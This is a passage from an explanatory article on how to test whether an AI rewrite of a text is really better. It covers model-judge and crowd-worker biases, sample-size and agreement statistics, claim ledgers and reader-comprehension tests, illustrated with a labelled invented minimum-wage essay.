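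Wu and Aji then asked the judges to compare the answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helped GPT-4 considerably. On accuracy alone, it rated short correct answers at 1158, well above long ones with several minor errors (993) or major errors (794). Ungrammatical answers, at 1018, also moved above those with major errors. The crowd workers did not improve. For accuracy, they rated short answers at 963 when the answers were correct and 955 when they contained major errors. A separate question about accuracy evidently doesn't help judges who don't check the facts.

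Asking separate questions doesn't keep the marks fully independent either. GPT-4 rated language in a separate query, yet its language rating fell from 1415 for correct answers to 995 for answers with major factual errors, even though neither type should have contained language mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar effect in people. They sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. For the essays, one group of teachers could mark correctness and another could mark clarity, so that no teacher's clarity mark influences their own correctness mark.

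### Confident wording hides errors

Tone can also bias separate marks. Hosking and colleagues told five language models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain when answering prompts. Crowd workers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in answers that sounded assertive. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may also sound more assertive.

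The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, since they designed the experiment. Their judges were crowd workers, and economics teachers may be harder to mislead about economics. Hedging didn't sway the human judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, but the questions there had known answers. A revision that replaces "may have reduced employment" with "reduced employment" could therefore get a higher mark for correctness from a teacher who doesn't look up the study. The marking guide should require teachers to check whether the evidence supports each claim as strongly as the essay states it.

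### Professional writers and editors as judges

For fiction and personal essays, correctness matters less and writing skill matters more, so professional writers are a natural choice of judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues hired professional writers, who made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of machine-written fiction and creative non-fiction. A language model also used examples of these edits to find and rewrite weak passages in such paragraphs. Experts who ranked the results preferred the writers' edits to the model's, and the model's edits to the unedited text.

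Models had trouble reproducing this kind of judgment. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five collections of writing preferences and found that leading models did little better than chance at picking the preferred text. In one example, a model rated its own paragraph above one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. A model trained on the professional writers' edits did better, and its scores agreed with those of professionals in a further test. These results are from early 2025, so current models may do better.

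Blinded readers don't always prefer human prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), writers with a master's degree in creative writing and a second group of readers compared human and machine-written excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The paper reports that readers preferred the output of AI trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert human writers.

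In a recent study of academic reviewing, experts and a model judge both rated AI reviews above human ones. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 reviews by well-paid academics with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, GPT-5.5 rated Claude's review higher overall in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred Claude's review 87% of the time.

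If each editor judged all ten pairs, the 87% represents 26 of 30 verdicts, but those verdicts cover only ten pairs of reviews. Even if the AI reviews had won all ten comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for their true win rate would extend down to about 69%. King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, to test whether the model judge simply favoured machine prose, and checked the claims in each review against the paper. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, which is stronger evidence of better substance than the preferences are.

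NeurIPS is running a larger blinded comparison for its 2026 conference. It randomly assigns participating reviewers to work on each paper without AI, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results yet. Even a clear difference in ratings would need a check for length, because padding influenced its reviewers' ratings in 2022.

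### How many essays are enough?

The number of essays depends on the size of the gain and on how much the differences between paired marks vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ with a test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

essays, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a revision's mark and its original's. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call *power*. If σ is 1.5, detecting a gain of 0.3 takes about 197 essays, so the invented 200 are just enough. A gain of 0.1 is a third of the size and takes nine times as many, about 1,770.

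Some of that standard deviation reflects real variation in how much the essays improved, and the rest reflects the teachers' inconsistency. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a single teacher's mark misses the essay's true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each difference involves two marks, so

σ² = 0.5² + 1² + 1² = 2.25,

which gives the σ of 1.5. Averaging three teachers' marks for each version reduces σ² to 0.92, and 80 essays are then enough to detect a gain of 0.3. But that takes 480 readings, compared with 394 for 197 essays and one teacher per version. If essays are plentiful, it is cheaper to add essays than teachers. If only 200 exist, using three teachers per version lowers the smallest gain they can reliably detect from 0.30 to 0.19.

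These calculations assume that the teachers' errors are independent. If the same three teachers mark every essay and all like crisp topic sentences, their shared preference will raise every revision's mark, and adding more essays won't cancel the effect. A panel of 20 teachers from different schools is safer than three who each mark many essays.

Testing for a simple preference also takes more pairs than people may expect. It takes about 47 pairs to distinguish a true 70% win rate from an even split. If the true win rate is 58%, as one of the earlier corrections for length suggested, it takes about 305.

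### How much do the experts agree?

Two teachers will agree fairly often by chance. If each prefers the revision in 70% of pairs and their choices are unrelated, they will agree on 58% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Teachers who agree on 70% of the pairs would then have a kappa of 0.12 / 0.42, or 0.29.

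Kappa can be low even when the teachers agree on nearly every pair. Suppose the revisions are so much better that each teacher prefers them in 95% of pairs, and the teachers agree on 92% of pairs. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.91 for the same verdicts. By that measure, agreement among their crowd workers was 0.64 on factual errors and 0.94 on refusals to answer. Wu and Aji report a kappa of only 0.08 between crowd workers and experts, which can't be compared with those AC1 values. An evaluator should therefore report the percentage of agreement and how often each teacher preferred the revision, as well as the coefficient.

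Real experts often disagree. Goldberg and colleagues found disagreement rates of 28% to 32% between people rating the same reviews, about the same as for reviewers rating papers. Baumann and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments suggesting that different reviewers would have reached a different decision on about half of the accepted papers.

Model judges often agree more with each other than with people. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, but only 0.09 and 0.14 with the experts. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different model reviewers, and 0.15 between model and human scores. This agreement doesn't show that the models are more accurate, because they may share biases, which don't cancel out the way several people's independent mistakes partly do.

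### When the experts find no difference

Suppose one teacher per version gives the originals a mean of 6.1 and the revisions 6.2. With 200 essays and a σ of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. The result isn't statistically significant, but if the teachers use the scale roughly as the model judge does, it rules out the full one-point gain. It doesn't rule out the 0.3-point gain that could still be due to better content after the paraphrase controls. An evaluator who decided in advance that only a gain of at least 0.5 would matter could conclude that the rewriting had failed. One who cared about a gain of 0.2 would need more essays or more teachers.

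Like a model judge, the panel needs a positive control, such as essays with planted errors or missing evidence. If the teachers don't mark those essays down, their failure to find an improvement is very weak evidence that there was none.

A randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, shows how easily people could misread a null result. Kim and colleagues compared a policy that banned reviewers from using language models with one that allowed limited help, such as polishing their wording. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length reduced the difference to 0.04. But among 560 papers reviewed under both policies, the difference was −0.007, which seems to contradict the first result.

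The 95% interval for that second estimate, −0.112 to 0.097, includes 0.08. Its width implies a σ of about 1.26, so detecting a gain of 0.08 with 80% power would take roughly 1,950 papers. The policies also changed behaviour less than planned. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The null result therefore provides little evidence about whether a model's help improves a review.

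Agreement may also be low because the experts want different things. Suppose economics teachers mark the revisions 0.5 higher than the originals, while writing teachers mark them 0.5 lower. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is zero, and recruiting more of both only makes that estimate more precise. Asking the teachers to mark some essays again a few weeks later would help distinguish different standards from carelessness. Teachers with different standards will repeat their own marks and still disagree with each other, as the engineering and literature professors in Mendelsohn and Cumming's study still did after six months. In that case, the evaluator should report the two groups separately and rely on the one whose standards fit the essays' purpose.

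## Can a gain be confirmed without asking anyone which text is better?

Some gains can. A rewritten program either passes its tests or fails them, and a revised essay either contains an invented statistic or it doesn't. Results like these don't depend on a judge's taste in prose, but each covers only part of what makes a text good:

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
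| **Code that passes tests** | Correct behaviour on the tested inputs | Other inputs, security, and how easily a programmer can read the code |
| **Answers that match a key** | A correct final answer | The reasoning and the explanation |
| **Factual errors removed and introduced** | Accuracy | Whether the facts matter or support the argument |
| **Required points covered** | Completeness, against a list fixed in advance | Anything not on the list, and how well the text makes each point |
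| **Readers' performance after reading** | Whether the text informs or helps its readers | Whether they enjoyed it, and whether what they learned is true |

### Counting what a rewrite breaks

A revision can raise the total score while introducing new errors. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 exam questions correctly, revises all its answers and then gets 154 right. It may have corrected four answers and broken none, or corrected 12 and broken eight. In the second case the gain could easily be luck. If each of the 20 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. An evaluator should therefore report both the corrections and the new errors. The same goes for programs, where a revision may pass a new test and fail an old one.

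Tests can show a real improvement in code. *RefineCoder* (2025) trained two models on programs that had gone through rounds of criticism and improvement, and their average pass rates rose by 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points. These gains came from training the models rather than from revising a particular program. A pass rate also means little if the model has already seen the test problems, so the study measured how much its training data overlapped with them.

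Even with an answer key, something has to judge whether each answer matches it. A program can compare numbers, but researchers often use a model for answers written in prose. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Switching models changed how lenient the marking was by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 points. Originals and revisions therefore need the same marker and prompt. Even then, a marker that accepts nearly everything will miss a real improvement.

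The key must also test the intended quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) examined five public sets of labels that researchers use to validate judges. Judges designed to be blind to the intended quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. Agreement with a key is convincing only if it is clearly higher than such a blind judge can reach.

### Do judges' preferences follow these measures?

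Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared judges' preferences with tests that have right answers. They first looked at how eight leading models scored on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM use questions with known answers, Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses a model judge to compare answers to 500 questions. These are the correlations between the scores:

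| Leaderboards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| **LiveBench and HELM** | 0.94 |
| **Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena** | 0.81 |
| **HELM and Chatbot Arena** | 0.68 |
| **LiveBench and Chatbot Arena** | 0.65 |
| **LiveBench and Arena-Hard** | 0.51 |
| **HELM and Arena-Hard** | 0.40 |

The abstract says that model judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. These figures don't support so strong a claim. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be strong or absent.

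Feuer and colleagues then combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 items with known answers. They used it to study *preference optimisation*, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are the scores of three small models before and after it:

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
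| **Tulu** | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| **Magpie** | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| **UltraChat** | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

(An appendix gives two different figures for UltraChat: 4.4 for its first Arena-Hard score and 46.8 for its safety after training.)

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the models, while all three lost knowledge. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. But Magpie's safety score rose by five points, so its gain on Arena-Hard may not have been entirely stylistic. The answers may also have become more helpful in ways the 19 tests don't measure.

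To see what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked four of them to score answers on five criteria and give an overall score. The instructions did not rank the criteria. Across the models tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the score for style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave style far more weight than the instructions implied. The correlations alone can't establish that, because a judge that rates an answer highly for its content may also give it a high style mark. In an analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments, the marks for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, which fits this explanation. Either way, a "correctness" mark from such a judge is a poor substitute for checking the facts.

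In a further experiment, altering an important fact in every one of a model's answers lowered its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the sarcasm affected every sentence and the false fact only one. In the printed example, the altered fact was in the middle of a long answer, where advice to normalise some data became advice not to. Still, 13% is a small penalty when every answer contains a serious mistake.

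### Newer judges

The judges in that study date from 2023 and 2024. The earlier experiments by Soumik and by Yin and colleagues suggest that most newer judges still prefer well-formatted answers, but rarely favour a wrong maths answer because of its formatting.

Arena-Hard has also changed, and its official version now uses Gemini 2.5 with style control, according to Yorke (2026) in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. Yorke kept two models' answers to 500 questions fixed and told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first when judging them. The total score fell by only 0.49 points on a 100-point scale, but the result changed on 26.9% of questions. Most of those changes were probably noise, because rerunning the standard instructions changed 21.2%.

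GPT-4.1 may have followed the instruction even though the total stayed steady, since the two models' answers may have been about equally accurate. We have no answer key for these comparisons, so we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better. The reruns on the invented essays suggest that a single verdict isn't reliable enough to decide which version of an essay to keep.

### Ten attempts at the same task

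A loop that writes ten versions and keeps the best has ten chances to succeed, which can raise its results even if the judge's advice is useless. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, JETTS, that accounts for this.

In its refinement task, a model writes a first answer, then revises it up to nine times, each time after criticism from a judge. The judge then picks the best version. To count as a success, that version has to beat two baselines. One is the first answer, and the other is the answer the same judge picks from a set of ten, which contains the first answer and nine others the model wrote without feedback.

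One result shows why the second baseline matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved 24.7% of a set of hard maths problems at the first attempt and 29.8% after criticism from the largest judge. Making ten fresh attempts raised the score more than the criticism did. The model reached 36.7% when the same judge picked from the ten answers, and 33.1% when the most common answer was used, which needs no judge.

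The results below are the published ratios averaged over six judges and four models. A ratio of 1.00 means no difference, and a lower ratio means refinement did worse than the baseline.

| Task | Compared with the first answer | Compared with the judge's pick of ten |
|---|---|---|
| **School maths (GSM8K)** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Hard maths (MATH)** | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| **Hard maths (CHAMP)** | 1.00 | 1.02 |
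| **Code (HumanEval+)** | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| **Code (MBPP+)** | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| **Code (BigCodeBench)** | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| **Open requests (AlpacaEval)** | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| **Checkable instructions (IFEval)** | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that refinement did not meaningfully beat both baselines on any task. For code, it often beat the judge's pick of ten, but only because the judges chose programs that were on average worse than the first answer. An evaluator who compared refinement only with the judge's pick would have credited the feedback with improving code that had actually got slightly worse.

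Refinement gains the most over the first answer on AlpacaEval, the only one of the eight tasks scored by a judge's preference. It still did 17% worse there than picking from ten fresh attempts. Some of the advantage of picking may itself be stylistic, since one model judge can select an answer whose style another model judge scores highly.

Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 refinements and found that the judges' comments often focused on style. In one problem, the model had to count the squares in a five-by-five grid that contain the centre. It answered 14 instead of 19, but the judge praised the solution as easy to follow, so the mistake stayed. In another case the answer was correct, but the judge complained that the solution had too many steps, and the model kept revising it.

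These results do not show that feedback never helps. The judges were specialised models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models. And although both methods were allowed the same number of attempts, the refinement loop often stopped early, which left the judge with fewer than ten versions to choose from.

The same baseline works for the essays. Suppose the loop wrote ten revisions of each essay and kept the one with the highest score. The evaluator would have the same model rewrite each original ten times without feedback, and have the same judge choose one. If the scores of those rewrites have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of ten will be about 0.77 above their average. Most of a one-point gain could then come from choosing among rewrites. The evaluator should score the chosen versions with a different measure, because the judge may have chosen some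 whose scores were high by chance.

### A claim ledger

For factual prose, an evaluator can count what happened to each claim. Take this invented paragraph from one of the 200 essays:

> In 2019 the city raised its minimum wage from $10 to $13. Restaurant employment did not fall over the next year. It did not fall in the neighbouring town either, where the wage stayed at $10. Some restaurant owners cut their workers' hours instead. The rise affected 2,000 workers, a fifth of the city's 8,000 restaurant staff.

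The model turns it into this:

> Restaurant employment held steady in the year after the city raised its minimum wage from $10 to $13 in 2019, although critics had predicted disaster. It also held steady in the neighbouring town that kept the $10 wage. The rise reached 2,000 workers, a quarter of the city's 8,000 restaurant staff, and was worth up to $120 for a 40-hour week. Spending in local shops also grew by 6%, which shows how higher wages can benefit a whole community.

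Suppose the student's sources support everything in the original except "a fifth", which is an arithmetic mistake, and that they contain nothing about critics or shops. The ledger is then:

| Entry | Claims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | The wage rise; steady employment in the city; steady employment in the neighbouring town | 3 |
| **Corrected** | "A fifth" became "a quarter" | 1 |
| **Added with support** | Up to $120 a week, which follows from $3 an hour for 40 hours | 1 |
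| **Added without support** | The critics' prediction; the 6% rise in spending; the benefit to the whole community | 3 |
| **Lost** | Some owners cut hours | 1 |

The revision makes two improvements but introduces four new faults. One of the original's five claims was faulty, compared with three of the revision's eight. The claim it dropped matters more than a count suggests, because shorter hours could explain why nobody lost a job. Without that claim, the paragraph makes the policy look better than the evidence allows. A judge could still easily prefer the revision, because it flows better, corrects the fraction and ends with a striking statistic.

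There is no correct way to combine the entries into one score. A newspaper editor might reject the revision for the invented 6% alone, while a tutor might care most about the missing qualification. It is better to report the five counts separately and decide beforehand which faults are unacceptable. Claims kept from the original also need checking, since they may have been wrong to begin with.

The checkers don't need to know which text is the original. They can list the claims that appear only in text A, only in text B or in both, and mark each one as supported or not. The evaluator then reveals which text is the original and sorts the claims into "added" and "lost". Automatic claim matching can produce a first list, but it makes enough mistakes that a person should review the list.

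A claim can have a citation that doesn't support it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges accept such claims. It also scores judges by the reason they give for flagging a problem, because a judge can flag the right sentence for the wrong reason. For the essays, a checker could copy the exact words in the source that support each added claim.

This is slow, so an evaluator will probably check only a sample. If the checkers examine 40 of the 200 revisions, chosen at random, and find no invented claims, about a dozen of the 200 could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

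If the loop has several rounds, the ledger should compare the last version with the original, not just with the version before it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* reports that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 editing interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, so someone who reads only the latest changes could miss them.

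### What readers can do afterwards

A text with a perfect ledger can still confuse its readers. A *reader-performance test* measures what readers understand or can do after reading a text. The evaluator randomly gives each reader one version, then asks questions or sets a task. For the minimum wage paragraph, the evaluator might ask what happened to employment and whether the neighbouring town had raised its wage. As a harder task, readers could use the evidence to advise another city.

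The evaluator should base the questions on what readers need to know and write them before seeing the revision, because questions drawn from the revision would favour it. Someone who read the revised paragraph would answer "6%" when asked about spending in local shops, and an answer key based on that paragraph would mark this correct even though the claim was invented. A question about what some restaurant owners did instead of cutting jobs would show that the revision lost that claim. It also helps to give the questions to people who have read neither version, because a question that most of them answer correctly doesn't measure the text.

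These tests need many readers. Suppose each person answers one question, and the revision raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, a test needs about 2,300 readers per version. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of readers needed, but less than proportionally, because some people are better readers than others. The simplification study in the opening section, which found a gain of about this size, had thousands of participants.

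It is easier to ask people whether they understood, but their answers measure how well they feel they understood, not how much they learned. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that readers with scientific training favoured a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. It also notes that replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday phrases can make a summary easier to read but less precise. "NP-hard" has an exact meaning in computer science, and a reader who sees "very difficult" instead may feel that they understand the sentence better while learning less.

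Readability formulas score a text without anyone's preference. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that researchers often use them to assess plain-language summaries because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The formulas typically measure features like sentence length and syllable count, so a rewriter can improve its score by splitting sentences, whether or not anyone understands the result.

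### Why essays and fiction are harder

All these measures work best when people can agree in advance on what the text has to achieve. A program that calculates tax has a correct output for each income, and a report on a drug trial has to match the trial's data. A failed test or a misstated dose is a fault whatever the style, though the measures don't cover everything that matters, such as whether another programmer can maintain the code.

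Only some improvements to an argumentative essay can be confirmed this way. A ledger can show whether employment fell, but not whether the neighbouring town is a fair comparison or whether the essay answers the best objection to its thesis. A checklist can require an objection and a reply, but a weak objection with a glib reply would satisfy it. Counting how many readers change their minds wouldn't help either, because a misleading essay can also persuade people. These questions need expert ratings, which have weaknesses even when the experts are blinded.

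Personal essays pose a different problem, because often only the writer knows whether a claim is true. If a model adds that a student's voice shook at her first rehearsal, the student has to check that from memory. She could mark any added claims that are false. That would catch invented memories, but it wouldn't show whether the essay is more moving.

Most of the ledger does not apply to fiction. Nearly every sentence in a story is an unsupported claim, and a good revision may remove half of them. A checker can still count contradictions, such as a character who dies in one chapter and is alive in the next. Comprehension questions can mislead, because a plot summary would probably score higher than the story itself.
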